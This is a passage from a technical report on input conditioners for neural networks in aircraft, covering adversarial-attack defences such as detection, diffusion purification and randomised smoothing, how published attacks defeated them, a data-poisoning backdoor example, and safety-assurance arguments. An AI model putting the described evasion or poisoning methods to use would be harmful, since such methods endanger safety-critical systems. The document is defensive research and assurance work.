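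Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) note in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that attackers who knew how early defences worked repeatedly defeated them, even when those defences had scored well in tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that blurring and JPEG compression are weak partly because they leave an image almost unchanged. An attack designed for the bare network therefore needs little adjustment.

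The runway network's pre-processing discards far more, reducing 32,768 pixels to 128 values, but an attacker could still change each value by as much as each original pixel if neighbouring pixels changed together. For example, if every pixel in a box becomes 3 percent brighter, so does the average of its 16 brightest pixels. The final brightness adjustment removes only the part of the change that all the boxes share.

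### Detecting and rejecting

A conditioner could instead try to recognise an attack and reject it. The image detectors that look for ordinary shifts are poorly suited to this, since an adversarial image can resemble the training data closely. Katz and colleagues use the network's own behaviour. Their method runs the network on the input and on *k* copies with small random changes, then counts how many copies get the same class as the input. A genuine image usually keeps its class. An adversarial one often sits in a small pocket of wrong answers, so many of its copies get a different class. If the count is too low, the method flags the output for a person to examine. (Since it needs the network's answers, it is strictly an output check.)

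Tests on genuine images and known attacks determine the size of the random changes and the threshold, which are set separately for each class. Katz and colleagues report very high success rates for some classes, which they consider sufficient for aerospace requirements. That conclusion is bold, because regulators accept a catastrophic failure only if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour, and nobody can estimate such a rate for an opponent who chooses when to act. Detection rates for known attacks also may not hold for an attack designed to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten earlier detection methods in 2017.

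An attacker can also target the rejection mechanism itself. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers rarely succeed at the first attempt, even with full knowledge of a system, and suggested that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs. This makes sense for an online service, but on a runway an attacker could exploit the same rule to make all three channels reject their images at once, causing a catastrophic loss of steering data. There would also be no time for a person to examine flagged images.

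### Rebuilding the image

Purification replaces the input with a similar image from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic data. The new image should keep the subject and lose the attacker's changes. Early versions used autoencoders and other image generators. In 2022, Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model. DiffPure adds random noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then removes the noise in many small steps. The method is attractive as a conditioner because developers do not have to retrain the classifier.

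Nie and colleagues reported that a classifier with DiffPure correctly labeled 70.64 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 images. Liu and Wei recount that this figure fell as the tests improved, to 46.84 and 45.83 percent in two later evaluations and to 16.8 percent in a third, which controlled the random noise.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) identified two faults in earlier tests. Errors in the software had weakened the attacks, and most researchers had purified each finished attack image only once. The second fault matters because the purifier's output is random, so an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one purified copy to be misclassified. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one error in ten copies is 65 percent.

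Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults and tested DiffPure and GDMP, a variant that uses the original input as a guide. They used 256 images from CIFAR-10 and 256 from ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage classified correctly. In the third column, an image counts as correct only if the classifier was right on all ten purified copies (eight for ImageNet).

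| Purifier and images | No attack | Small changes, every copy right | Small changes, majority vote | Smooth changes, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 89.1 | 17.2 | 39.5 | 3.1 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 7.0 | 16.8 | 0.4 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 74.2 | 12.1 | 29.7 | 0.0 |
| GDMP, ImageNet | 69.1 | 20.7 | 32.8 | 0.4 |

Voting across copies helped against small changes to individual pixels but gave almost no protection against smoother changes, which are still hard to notice even though they exceed the usual pixel limit. MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, had the largest drop. Its designers had reported 92.67 percent accuracy under attack, but Kassis and colleagues measured 2.73 percent when every copy had to be right.

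Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals rather than back towards them, increasing the average distance from about 1.1 to 3.6. Much of the apparent protection came from randomness, which made harmful changes harder to find. When they used the same random numbers to design and test the attack, accuracy fell from 71.9 to 23.7 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7 to 29.5 percent on ImageNet.

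The remaining protection is real because, with the random numbers fixed, the purifier shrank the differences between neighbouring images to about a quarter of their original size, so fewer images crossed a boundary between classes. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so 23.7 percent is a pessimistic figure for a single attempt. It is still a better guide for a safety assessment than 71.9 percent, because it does not depend on the attacker searching poorly.

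Wesego and Rooshenas have since proposed TARO, which combines estimates of the clean image made at several noise levels. It achieved about 88 percent accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, while DiffPure achieved 51 percent in the same test. Under a more thorough attack on 128 images, the basic version fell to 71 percent, but a version that also models typical attacks scored 87.5 percent. In a test on 64 images, this second version scored 90 percent against the smooth changes that defeat DiffPure. These are the best results for purification here, and the designers took care to avoid the earlier testing errors. But the second version learned from examples of attacks, so it may not do as well against new kinds, and both versions slow the classifier.

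Testing such defences takes a lot of computation, which partly explains the small samples. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier was so slow that one high-end graphics processor could test only 16 images a day. The worst-case accuracy was 14.1 percent.

### Randomised smoothing with a denoiser

Randomised smoothing also adds noise to the input, but Cohen and colleagues published a mathematical proof for it in 2019. *Beyond Classification* (2025) lists three steps for the version with a denoiser: adding normally distributed noise, removing it with a diffusion model and classifying the result. The system repeats these steps thousands of times with fresh noise and outputs the most frequent class.

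The theorem, as Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state it, gives a certified radius

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise, *p*A is the probability that the model assigns the winning class to a noisy copy, and *p*B is the probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The size of a change to the input is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. No change smaller than *R* can alter the winning class, whatever method the attacker uses.

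Take *σ* = 0.5, *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28,

*R* = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. If an attacker changes an image by a total of *r*, a result that had probability *p* will have a probability between Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/*σ*) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) + *r*/*σ*). In the example, a change of 0.3 leaves the winner with at least 75 percent of the votes and the runner-up with at most 25 percent. At 0.64, both could reach 50 percent, so the guarantee covers only smaller changes. The guarantee does not depend on how the network or the denoiser works.

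The system cannot know *p*A exactly, so it estimates a cautious lower limit from the votes. With 10,000 votes and a permitted error probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives a lower limit of only 0.9993, so the radius cannot exceed 3.2*σ*. A larger radius needs more noise, which makes the image harder to classify. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*. With *σ* = 0.25, accuracy was 87 percent without an attack, 57 percent at a radius of 0.5, and zero at 1.0. With *σ* = 1.0, the three figures were 48, 32 and 19 percent.

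The denoiser allows the use of a classifier that never trained on noisy images, but it introduces its own errors. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that its output is *x* + *σ*(*n* − *n̂*), where *n* is the true noise and *n̂* is the denoiser's estimate, both before scaling by *σ*. Unless the estimate is perfect, the classifier receives an image unlike its training data. They therefore trained the classifier further on the denoiser's worst outputs. This supports assuring a conditioner and its network as one component, because a conditioner that alters inputs changes what the network has to handle.

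The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the percentage of images for which the answer was correct and provably stable at the given radius. The 2022 results are for Carlini and colleagues' original diffusion-based method.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, ready-made classifier | 62 | 54 | 40 | 30 | 13 |
| 2022, classifier with further training | 68 | 59 | 49 | 39 | 22 |
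| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The newest figures come from 100 images, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. They also combine two noise levels. The system that achieved 56 percent at a radius of 1.5 cannot certify anything at 2.0.

### What the guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small for a large image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changed them all equally, the guarantee would cover a change of less than half a step out of 255 in each. A visible patch is far outside the radius. For example, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 has a total size of about 43, almost 70 times as large. The smooth changes that defeated the purifiers may also be too large for the guarantee to cover.

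The guarantee covers only the stability of the output, so if most noisy copies of a taxiway get the class "runway", the system can certify that wrong answer. The published tests used classifiers, whereas the runway network outputs a distance and an angle. The bound holds for any yes-or-no result, so a designer could apply it to a question such as whether the aircraft is more than 3 metres left of the centre line. But the noise could hide the line. In a typical daytime image after pre-processing, the pixel values of paint and asphalt might differ by 0.2, much less than the noise's standard deviation of 0.5.

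The number of network runs is another obstacle. *RRISE* (2026) cites up to 100,000 runs per ImageNet image in the original work, which would take over 1,500 hours for 50,000 images on a graphics processor. Sun and colleagues measured about 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 runs. A camera with 30 frames a second allows 33 milliseconds per frame, enough for about 23 runs at that speed, and an aircraft computer would probably be slower. Even if all 23 runs agreed, the radius at *σ* = 0.5 would be only about 0.32.

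*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the proof for each image with a check calibrated on a set of ordinary images, which reduces the work from 2,000 runs to 51. At a radius of 0.14, 56 percent of ImageNet images passed the check, compared with 70 percent for full smoothing. The guarantee is also weaker. On average, at most 5 percent of future inputs will pass the check with a class that an attacker has changed, but the rate could be much higher for one class or one type of scene. This is a serious weakness for a landing system, because an attacker can choose the airport and the time of day.

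### What counts as a valid input?

All these defences assume a clear difference between acceptable and unacceptable inputs. Evtimov and colleagues, who examined deployed systems with millions of users, object that for many applications nobody has defined it. A self-driving car should ignore a picture of a stop sign on an advertisement, but the picture may look exactly like a real sign. The usual training sets don't label printed or projected objects separately from real ones, so they don't teach a network to distinguish them. A runway system can't simply reject painted shapes, because it must recognise markings painted on the ground.

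They also doubt that a learned filter could solve the problem, since an attacker might deceive both the filter and the main network with one input. Later results on purifiers support this concern. Kassis and colleagues attacked the purifier and the classifier together and defeated both.

Evtimov and colleagues add that few attackers of deployed systems can alter individual pixels. Those who can may also be able to replace the whole image, while others have to place stickers, objects or projections in front of the sensor. Proofs about tiny pixel changes therefore address an unlikely form of attack. Physical attacks have to work from many distances and angles, which helps the defender. In their video experiments, the network's output under such attacks varied greatly from frame to frame, so they suggest treating inconsistency over time as a warning sign. They also expect combining different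 kinds of sensor to make attacks harder.

This reply is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Evtimov and colleagues give no figures for how many attacks a consistency check would catch or how many ordinary scenes it would reject. Other researchers have built objects that deceive laser-based sensors, though these are more conspicuous and harder to make than stickers.

Suppose an attack on the runway system makes the reported position jump 2 metres between frames at 30 frames a second. A simple check would reject the change, because the aircraft would have to be sliding sideways at 60 metres a second. A false drift of 5 centimetres a frame is only 1.5 metres a second and might pass that check, but motion sensors would show that the aircraft was not drifting. A false centre line 5 metres to one side would be harder to detect, because it would be the same in every frame and in all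 three channels, and the aircraft's motion relative to it would match the motion sensors' readings. To detect it, the system would need an independent measurement of absolute position, such as satellite navigation accurate to well under 5 metres.

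## How is the conditioned component argued to be safe?

Every conditioner that researchers have tested misses some off-nominal inputs or blocks some good ones, so adding a conditioner is not enough to show that a component is safe. Developers have to explain to an aviation authority why the whole component is acceptable despite the conditioner's errors. Engineers call such a structured explanation an assurance argument.

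An assurance argument supports a claim with premises, which are statements that must be either true or false. The reasoning explains why the claim follows from the premises. The evidence, such as test results or design reviews, shows that the premises are true.

Take the claim that the battery monitor always requests a recharge when the charge is below 27 percent. One premise could be that the network's estimate is at most 3 percentage points too high for every input the conditioner accepts, and another that the monitor requests a recharge whenever the conditioner rejects an input. The monitor also requests one whenever the estimate is 30 percent or less. Since the conditioner either accepts or rejects every input, the claim follows. Discharge tests could support the first premise and software tests the second.

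The argument and its evidence together make up a safety case, which regulations require in industries such as nuclear energy and air traffic control. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a safety case applies only within a stated context. The battery example covers only situations in which the network and the link to the charger both work.

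### The three Overarching Properties

The Overarching Properties are a possible alternative to the many detailed objectives in existing aviation standards. Daw and Holloway (2025) trace them to an FAA-sponsored workshop that invited specialists from several countries to condense the objectives for software, hardware and whole systems into a small set. Two more meetings followed in April and July 2016. The participants first called the condensed objectives "meta-objectives" and later settled on three properties.

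| Property | What developers have to show | How the battery monitor could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour | No requirement covers an impossible load voltage |
| Correctness | The implementation matches the defined intended behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions | The charge estimate is 10 points too high in the cold |
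| Innocuity | Anything in the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not call for has no unacceptable impact | Leftover test code sometimes cancels a recharge |

The desired behaviour is what the stakeholders need, including any constraints they set. The defined intended behaviour is the written form of this, usually a set of requirements. Foreseeable operating conditions include normal conditions and all known abnormal ones. A broken temperature sensor is foreseeable, so a component that responds wrongly to one lacks Correctness, even if its network is accurate whenever the sensor works. The argument therefore has to cover how the component handles off-nominal inputs.

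A product needs all three properties, but developers can demonstrate them in any order. Michael Holloway's 2019 explanation of the properties, published by NASA, describes them as sufficient for approving anything used on an aircraft, but it is not official guidance. The properties also leave the applicant a lot of work. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls them too abstract to serve as a complete method of compliance until someone refines them for a particular technology. Paul and colleagues attempted this refinement for neural networks in 2023 and believed they were the first to do so in a general form.

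### Hybrid certification

Most of an aircraft system that contains a neural network is still conventional, so Paul and colleagues adopted a hybrid approach from *Overarching Properties as means of compliance* (Daw, Beecher and colleagues, 2021). Developers use existing standards for the parts that those standards cover, and the Overarching Properties for the rest. In the backup power unit, DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, applies to the conventional software. The new arguments apply only to the two learned components, which estimate the battery's health and charge.

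This lets a company reuse already approved software and gives an authority fewer unfamiliar arguments to judge. But the developers must state in their certification plan which method applies to each part, and they must separately assure the connections between parts. Paul and colleagues expect existing standards to cover those connections.

Paul and colleagues treat the conditioner and the network as one component. A simple range check is ordinary code, so developers could have approved the conditioner under DO-178C and used the new argument only for the network. Combining the two makes the argument longer, but it requires someone to show that the conditioner's limits suit this network. If engineers approved the conditioner separately, they could show that it enforces a limit of 55 °C without checking whether the network works at 54 °C.

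According to a 2026 report by Paul and colleagues, the hybrid approach's argument about the component assumes that other engineers have verified the image pre-processing upstream and the requirements on the flight management system downstream. If they have not, the component may be unsafe even if every premise about it is true. Developers also have to assess all three properties in the same context. For example, they could not show Intent for landings by day and night and then show Correctness from daytime tests alone.

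### Intent

The 2023 argument supports Intent with four premises, A1 to A4. A1 is that the requirements correctly address all the stakeholders' constraints on the component. A2 is that there is a way to verify that the component meets the requirements.

Premise A3 states that the development data contain no malicious or incorrect samples. Good test results would not be enough to show this. An attacker could add training pictures that combine a small white square with a wrong heading, so that the network learns to output that heading whenever the square appears. The separate qualification pictures would contain no such squares, so the network would pass. The conditioner might also fail to reject pictures with the square if engineers had set its limits from the same corrupted data.

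Premise A4 states that the component will address off-nominal inputs correctly. Paul and colleagues added it because the development data may be sparse, which makes the network prone to errors on unusual inputs. They use the conditioner to satisfy this premise. Their explanation of Intent also covers incorrect and adversarial inputs. A4 is therefore very hard to satisfy for a camera system, since no known conditioner reliably stops an attacker who knows how it works.

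### Correctness

The Correctness argument starts with the premise that the developers built the network from the intended development data (B1). B2 states that the qualification data appropriately represent the foreseeable operating conditions. B3 and B4 together state that the component satisfies all the constraints in its requirements. The last premise is that the implementation handles all off-nominal inputs correctly.

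The general description labels this last premise B4, but the list of evidence for the battery monitor labels it B5 and supports it with robustness testing. B5 is the more likely label, because the general description uses B2 for two different premises, which probably made its later numbers one too low.

A4 is about the plan for off-nominal inputs, and B5 is about whether the finished software carries it out. If the monitor is required to report a failure above 55 °C and a programmer types 550 by mistake, A4 may hold but B5 does not. If the requirements don't cover an impossible cycle count, the software can follow them exactly even though A4 is false.

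The 2026 report adds a rule that development and qualification must not share data. Developers who knew the qualification data might tune the network to do well on them, and testers who knew the development data might be biased towards passing or failing the network. Both datasets still have to reflect the same operating conditions, so they will resemble each other statistically.

### Innocuity

In conventional software, engineers can look for code that no requirement calls for and remove it or show that it is harmless. They cannot do this for a neural network, because nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Paul and colleagues therefore took an indirect route with two premises. C1 states that the component's safety assessment identifies every failure that could have an unacceptable impact. C2 states that the requirements mitigate all of these failures. (The 2026 version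 also allows requirements on the downstream component to do so.)

The reasoning resembles a proof by contradiction. It starts from the assumption that some unneeded part of the component could cause unacceptable harm. By C1, the safety assessment lists that failure, and by C2, a requirement mitigates it. If the component has Correctness, it meets the requirement, so the harm cannot occur, which contradicts the assumption.

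The argument is valid, but it makes Innocuity depend on Correctness. Paul and colleagues accept this because a product needs all three properties anyway, though they call the solution ad hoc. This dependence also makes the conditioner more important than the list of premises suggests. If the conditioner lets through a value it should have stopped, B5 is false, so Correctness fails and so does the argument for Innocuity.

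C1 is the hardest of these premises to establish. The 2026 report concedes that, for systems in real-world environments, it is hard to prove that a list of failure conditions is complete. Searching for them was still worthwhile in the battery project because it led to the protections around each network.

### Evidence for the battery monitor

The battery monitor is only a level D application, so Paul and colleagues treated the networks as black boxes and looked for evidence about as rigorous as developers already provide for conventional level D software. Their worked example is the component that estimates charge.

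| Premise | Proposed evidence at level D |
|---|---|
| A1: requirements cover the stakeholders' constraints | Review of the requirements |
| A2: requirements are verifiable | Review of the qualification plan |
| A3: development data are free of malicious or incorrect samples | None, premise dropped |
| A4: off-nominal inputs are addressed | Review of requirements and design documents |
| B1: network comes from the intended data | None, premise dropped |
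| B2: qualification data represent operating conditions | Review of the qualification data |
| B3 and B4: component meets its requirements | Test results |
| B5: software handles off-nominal inputs | Robustness test results |
| C1: safety assessment identifies all relevant failures | Review of the safety assessment |
| C2: requirements mitigate those failures | Review of the requirements |

Paul and colleagues dropped A3 and B1, the two premises about development data, because they regard such data as roughly equivalent to the low-level requirements of conventional software. Developers of conventional software usually write high-level requirements, which state what a program must do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. At level D, developers do not have to review the quality of the low-level requirements or check the code against them.

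The analogy is weaker than it first appears, because a colleague can read code written from poor low-level requirements and notice a mistake, but can learn very little from reading a network's weights. The data are therefore the best record of what the developers tried to teach the network. The battery monitor's high-level requirements still give some protection, since they say that the training data must cover charges from 0 to 100 percent without large gaps. But nothing at level D would require anyone to look for corrupted samples. That may be acceptable for a monitor whose failure has minor consequences, but the premises would have to be restored at higher levels.

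For A4, the reviewer checks that "a mechanism exists" to address off-nominal inputs. This is weaker than the premise, since a mechanism can exist and be inadequate. The battery monitor's requirements would probably pass this check because they call for a failure indication when any of three inputs is out of range. However, they do not require the monitor to keep the bad value from the network or withhold the resulting estimate.

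Gaps in the requirements would also affect the robustness tests for B5. A tester can set the temperature to 90 °C and check for a failure indication, but the requirements don't specify what should happen when the load voltage is impossible. The NASA recordings came from working sensors in a laboratory, so someone would have to add faults for the tests, such as missing values, frozen readings and broken wires.

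The published requirements also contain two errors that a careful review for A1 should find. First, the three failure indications support a system requirement for the backup unit's "No Fault" signal, but the text of that requirement names "RIPS Active", which another requirement uses to show that the unit is supplying power to the recorder. Second, the threshold for recharging is 30 percent in the table of system requirements but 35 percent in the machine-readable version. These are small errors in a research example, but the first concerns the signal that would alert the crew or maintenance staff to a rejected input.

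Paul and colleagues store the requirements and hazards in a database called the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit, which can trace each requirement to the hazard it is supposed to mitigate. They plan to use the database to generate diagrams of the argument automatically. Such a tool can find a missing link, but both errors would leave all the links intact.

The diagrams in the 2023 report show each premise as a goal and mark in red the goals for which the researchers had not produced evidence. The researchers proposed the reviews and tests in the table but did not collect the results into a finished safety case. The battery monitor therefore shows how to lay out an argument, but nobody has yet used that argument to establish that the monitor is safe.

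### What if nobody has defined "off-nominal"?

B5 depends on knowing which inputs are off-nominal. Let *O* be the set of off-nominal inputs and *P* the set that the conditioner passes to the network. If the conditioner handles off-nominal inputs by blocking them, B5 requires

*O* ∩ *P* = ∅

meaning that no input belongs to both sets. For the battery monitor, a designer could define *O* as all readings outside the permitted ranges. Engineers could then verify B5 thoroughly, but it would establish very little, because the ranges include many readings unlike anything in the training data.

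Paul and colleagues have not defined which images count as off-nominal. They describe a premise as a statement that is either true or false, but "The component handles all off-nominal images correctly" is neither until someone specifies which images it covers. The safety argument for the runway system therefore does not yet establish its conclusion.

A useful definition of *O* has to be independent of the conditioner under test. If *O* were defined as whatever the conditioner rejects, *O* and the set of accepted inputs could never overlap, and B5 would be true of every conditioner, including one that accepts everything.

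A designer could avoid the problem by replacing B5 with a premise about results, for example that at most one accepted image in a million leads to a dangerous output. Nobody would have to decide whether a foggy picture was off-nominal. But to measure that rate, testers would need images that represent every condition the camera could be exposed to in service, including rare faults, so the argument would depend even more on B2.

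### What if the tests cannot cover every condition?

Paul and colleagues concede that B2 may be impossible to guarantee when the operating conditions involve continuous quantities. For example, there are infinitely many temperatures between 20 °C and 21 °C, but a test set contains only finitely many readings. In 2026, they wrote that qualification data for such conditions can only be sufficiently representative, and listed how to test representativeness efficiently as an open problem.

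If B2 means that the data capture every condition, it is false for both the battery monitor and the runway system, and the argument fails. If it means that the data are a fair sample, it can be true, but Correctness then becomes a matter of probability. Elementary statistics shows how much a fair sample can establish. If a component fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

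*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The combined test set for the runway network has 26,396 images. Even if the network had made no dangerous errors on them, the result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 8,800 images, with 95 percent confidence. At 30 images a second, that is about one failure every five minutes. An error on a single image may do no harm, but the calculation also overstates the evidence, because it treats successive images of one simulated runway as independent tests. Such evidence could support a level D component much more easily than a level A one.

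Engineers can check some networks completely instead of sampling. Christensen and colleagues point out that their Safety Nets have no generalisation gap (the difference between performance on known and new inputs) at the points in a table, because they store a correction for every error at those points. They contrast this with statistical bounds, which European guidance acknowledges are usually too loose for large networks.

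Engineers at Collins Aerospace, in a talk published by MathWorks, describe a method that also covers the space between such points. They divide the range of inputs into regions, and for each region a verification program tries to prove that the network's error stays below a set limit for every input. The method is meant for networks that approximate a known function and have a few bounded inputs.

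The battery networks would be harder to check. Dividing each input's range into ten parts gives 10 million regions for the health network's seven inputs and 10²⁵ for the charge network's 25. The Collins method uses regions of different sizes, which would reduce these numbers, but it also needs a reliable formula for the right answer, which nobody has for an ageing battery.

A conditioner could make such proofs more useful. If the verification program succeeded in some regions of the input space and failed in others, the conditioner could accept inputs only from the regions with a proof. "Off-nominal" would then mean any input outside those regions. This would work only for networks small enough to verify, and the component would still need a fallback for rejected inputs.

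### Defeaters and other learned systems

People who argue for a claim can easily overlook reasons to doubt it. A defeater is a specific doubt recorded against a claim, a premise or a step in the reasoning. The developers must then answer it with evidence, change the design, or openly accept the remaining doubt. The examples below are illustrations based on published designs, not findings from the case studies.

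| Premise | Possible defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A4, battery monitor | A mechanic may fit a new battery without resetting the cycle counter | A requirement to compare the count with the battery's behaviour |
| B2, battery monitor | The qualification data may contain no cold batteries | Discharge tests at −15 °C |
| B5, runway system | The filter may accept a taxiway as a runway | Tests with taxiway images from many airports |

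Defeaters are especially helpful for a conditioner because they turn the vague category of off-nominal inputs into a list of cases that engineers can test. The list can never be shown to be complete, so a premise with no known defeaters may still have some that nobody has found.

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) presents a case study of ADIMA, a system that identifies which devices are connected to an aircraft computer. ADIMA measures the voltage across a device at several currents and compares the resulting curve with those of known LED lights. An autoencoder, acting as an input conditioner, first tries to reproduce the curve. If the error is acceptable, a second network identifies the type of LED.

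The safety assessment for ADIMA shows how much can depend on the conditioner. Mistaking one LED colour for another has no effect on safety, but mistaking another device for an LED and powering it could start a fire, which Luettig and colleagues class as catastrophic. The autoencoder is meant to detect such devices. However, it might reproduce an ordinary resistor's straight-line curve well even without training on resistors, and so miss the resistor. A reviewer could record this as a defeater, which tests with a range of resistors would resolve.

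Unlike a range check, the autoencoder learns from data, as does the network behind it. The premises about development data therefore have to cover both, and a gap in the data could affect both. Luettig and colleagues report that applying the Overarching Properties helped them uncover several defeaters in the machine-learning technology they used. They also applied European guidance to the same system and met key objectives, although many others were not relevant because they concern human users.

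*Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) compares arguments for three machine-learning systems with different purposes, training processes and datasets. Paul and colleagues used defeaters to assess the remaining doubt. The three arguments shared some features, but differences in the technology and its use led to different strategies for showing assurance. This supports the decision to keep the 2023 premises general, but it also means that a developer has to do more than insert a system's details into them. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

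Sherifi (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace*, extends the approach to controllers that learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. He would use the Overarching Properties for the learned part, existing standards for the rest, and a monitor that can switch to a backup. For such a controller, B2 would have to cover the simulator's accuracy as well as the choice of test cases. The controller's actions also affect its next inputs, so a small steering error could lead it into conditions absent from its training. Sherifi outlines the argument but reports no tests of a finished controller.

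Paul and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Graydon and Cronin applied the properties to conventional software, an existing level C system that keeps drones out of restricted areas. To argue for Innocuity, they could use existing approval documents for parts such as the operating system. No comparable documents exist for a trained network, so its Innocuity has to rest on the safety assessment.

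The case studies suggest that the properties help developers find gaps, but the evidence comes from a small group of researchers. Zamira Daw and Holloway both co-wrote the 2021 study of hybrid certification and the comparison of three systems, and Daw also co-wrote the ADIMA paper. None of the studies shows that an authority would accept the arguments, or that two independent teams would reach the same verdict on the same component.

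Paterson and colleagues offer a different method, AMLAS, which builds a safety case in six stages. Developers define the component's role in the system, derive its safety requirements, and then assure the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. If tests reveal conditions in which the network breaks a safety requirement, the developers may have to revise its robustness requirements and collect more data. The 2026 FAA argument addresses many of the same issues, but Paul and colleagues describe it as mainly a design-time method. AMLAS has a separate stage for checking that the component still meets its safety requirements once it is part of the working system. For a conditioner, this stage could include measuring how often it rejects real inputs, since a rate far above the one in testing would be a sign that the qualification data did not represent actual use.

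## How are the conditioner's limits and code verified, and what do standards ask?

A safety argument for the component needs evidence that the conditioner's limits suit the network and that its code enforces them. If the conditioner consists of written rules, engineers can verify its code as conventional software. For example, a requirement sets an upper limit of 55 °C, a programmer writes the comparison, and a tester sends 55.1 °C to check that the conditioner rejects it.

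Testers can also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At design assurance level A, the aircraft software standard DO-178C requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A check that combines five conditions needs at least six such tests. This measurement is almost worthless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage.

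A conditioner that is itself a neural network, such as an autoencoder, needs its own training and qualification data. It may also fail on inputs unlike that data, which is the problem it was meant to solve. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) nor the FAA relaxes its requirements for a neural network that is only a small part of the system.

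Statistical checks fall between the two. The Mahalanobis distance is a short formula, and a tester can verify the code with a few points whose distances are known. But the code would pass these tests even if someone later loaded averages from the wrong type of battery, so engineers have to verify the stored numbers separately, including their source, units and version.

### A specification for one temperature sensor

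The battery monitor's published requirements give a temperature range but don't limit a reading's age or rate of change. A fuller specification could look like this, with illustrative numbers for everything except the range.

1. Each message from the sensor contains a temperature, a code for its unit and the time of measurement.
2. The conditioner accepts a reading only if it is a finite number from −15 to 55 and the code means degrees Celsius.
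3. It accepts a reading only if its age is between 0 and 2 seconds.
4. It accepts a reading only if it differs by no more than 5 °C from the reading taken 60 seconds earlier. It accepts nothing in the first 60 seconds after start-up.
5. If it rejects a reading, or has no reading less than 2 seconds old, it withholds the charge estimate and indicates a failure within 1 second.
6. A rejection under rule 4 for too large a change lasts until maintenance staff reset the conditioner.

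The range suits only a network with training data from −15 to 55 °C. Rule 6 closes a gap in rule 4. Suppose a loose connector makes the reading jump from 20 to 40 °C and stay there. The conditioner rejects the reading for a minute, but after that it compares 40 with 40 and, without rule 6, would accept the false temperature. However, rule 6 also means that a single glitch disables the monitor until somebody resets it. That is probably acceptable for a battery that staff can recharge as a precaution, but not for a landing system.

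### Tests derived from the specification

DO-178C requires tests with normal inputs and robustness tests with abnormal ones. The tests below assume that the sensor reports in steps of 0.1 °C.

| Test | Input | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Just inside the range | −14.9 and 54.9 °C | Accept |
| At the limits | −15.0 and 55.0 °C | Accept |
| Just outside the range | −15.1 and 55.1 °C | Reject |
| Largest permitted change | From 20.0 to 25.0 °C, and from 20.0 to 15.0 °C, in 60 seconds | Accept |
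| Change too large | From 20.0 to 25.1 °C, and from 20.0 to 14.9 °C, in 60 seconds | Reject |
| Lasting jump | From 20.0 to 40.0 °C, then steady for two minutes | Reject throughout |
| Stale data | A reading 2.0 seconds old, then one 2.1 seconds old | Accept, then reject |
| Wrong clock | A measurement time 1 second in the future | Reject |
| Frozen link | The same message repeated for 10 seconds | Reject after 2 seconds |
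| Missing data | No message for 4 seconds | Failure indication |
| Wrong unit | 50.0 with the code for Fahrenheit | Reject |
| Invalid number | Not a number, plus infinity, minus infinity | Reject |

Each test is meant to catch a particular mistake. The tests at the limits catch the use of "less than" instead of "less than or equal to". The tests with falling temperatures catch a missing absolute value, since a program that only checks whether the new reading minus the old one is at most 5 would accept a drop of any size.

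The readings sent before a test value can also affect the result. If a tester sends 20 °C for a minute and then 55.1 °C, the rate check will reject the second value, so the test will pass even if somebody has mistyped the upper limit as 550. To test the range check by itself, the tester has to start from a temperature close to the limit.

The unit code is necessary because a range check catches a wrong unit only if the error moves the value out of range. A battery at 10 °C has a Fahrenheit reading of 50, which the conditioner would accept as 50 °C without the code. The range check is even less likely to catch a wrong unit in the monitor's input for the time since the last charge, because Paul and colleagues allow values up to 36 million seconds. If an upstream program sent milliseconds, one hour would arrive as 3.6 million, which the network would treat as about 42 days. The range check would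 not detect the mistake until more than 10 hours after a charge.

### The value that passes both comparisons

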